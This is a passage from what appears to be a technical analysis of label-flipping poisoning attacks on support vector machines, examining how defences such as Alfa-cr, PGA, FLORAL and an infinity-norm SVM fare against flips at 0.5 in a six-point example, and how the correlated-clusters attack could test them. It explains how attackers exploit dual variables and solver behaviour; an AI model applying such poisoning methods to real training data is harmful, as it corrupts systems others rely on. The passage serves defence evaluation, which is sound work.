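which adds one linear term per point and requires new values for the constants $M^u_i$ and $M^v_i$. The correction even helps a gradient attacker. Alfa-cr and PGA get no gradient from reserve points, and the correction leaves fewer of them. At $\mu=0.1$, both points at 0.5 in the six-point example have positive dual variables before the attack, so PGA's gradient would now include them.

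An attacker can treat the infinity-norm SVM similarly, because the optimality conditions of a linear program can also be written as constraints. However, a linear program may have several solutions with different scores, so the calculation would have to assume that the victim's solver returns the worst one. Equal weights also do not stop the attack at 0.5. If all six points have coefficients of equal size, with signs matching their contaminated labels, the classifier still gets all four negative points wrong.

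FLORAL is harder to analyse because its flips are random, but the same attack shows that the dual variables alone cannot distinguish a poisoned label from a nearby honest label that now disagrees with it. Without a bias, all four points on the left have dual variables of 1 after the two flips at 0.5, and the points at 3 and 4 have smaller ones. With $k=2$ and $B=4$, the simulated attacker would choose two of the four left-hand points at random and flip their labels. It would restore both poisoned labels with probability 1/6, flip both honest labels with probability 1/6, and flip one of each with probability 2/3.

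A defender could test all three defences with the correlated-clusters attack of Xiao and colleagues. The attack needs no gradient, only the errors of a retrained model, so the defended learner can take the place of the plain SVM. For FLORAL, each candidate set of flips would take hundreds of training rounds, repeated several times to average out the randomness. That is feasible for the 500 crescent points but would take a lot of computation for the 20,000 film reviews.
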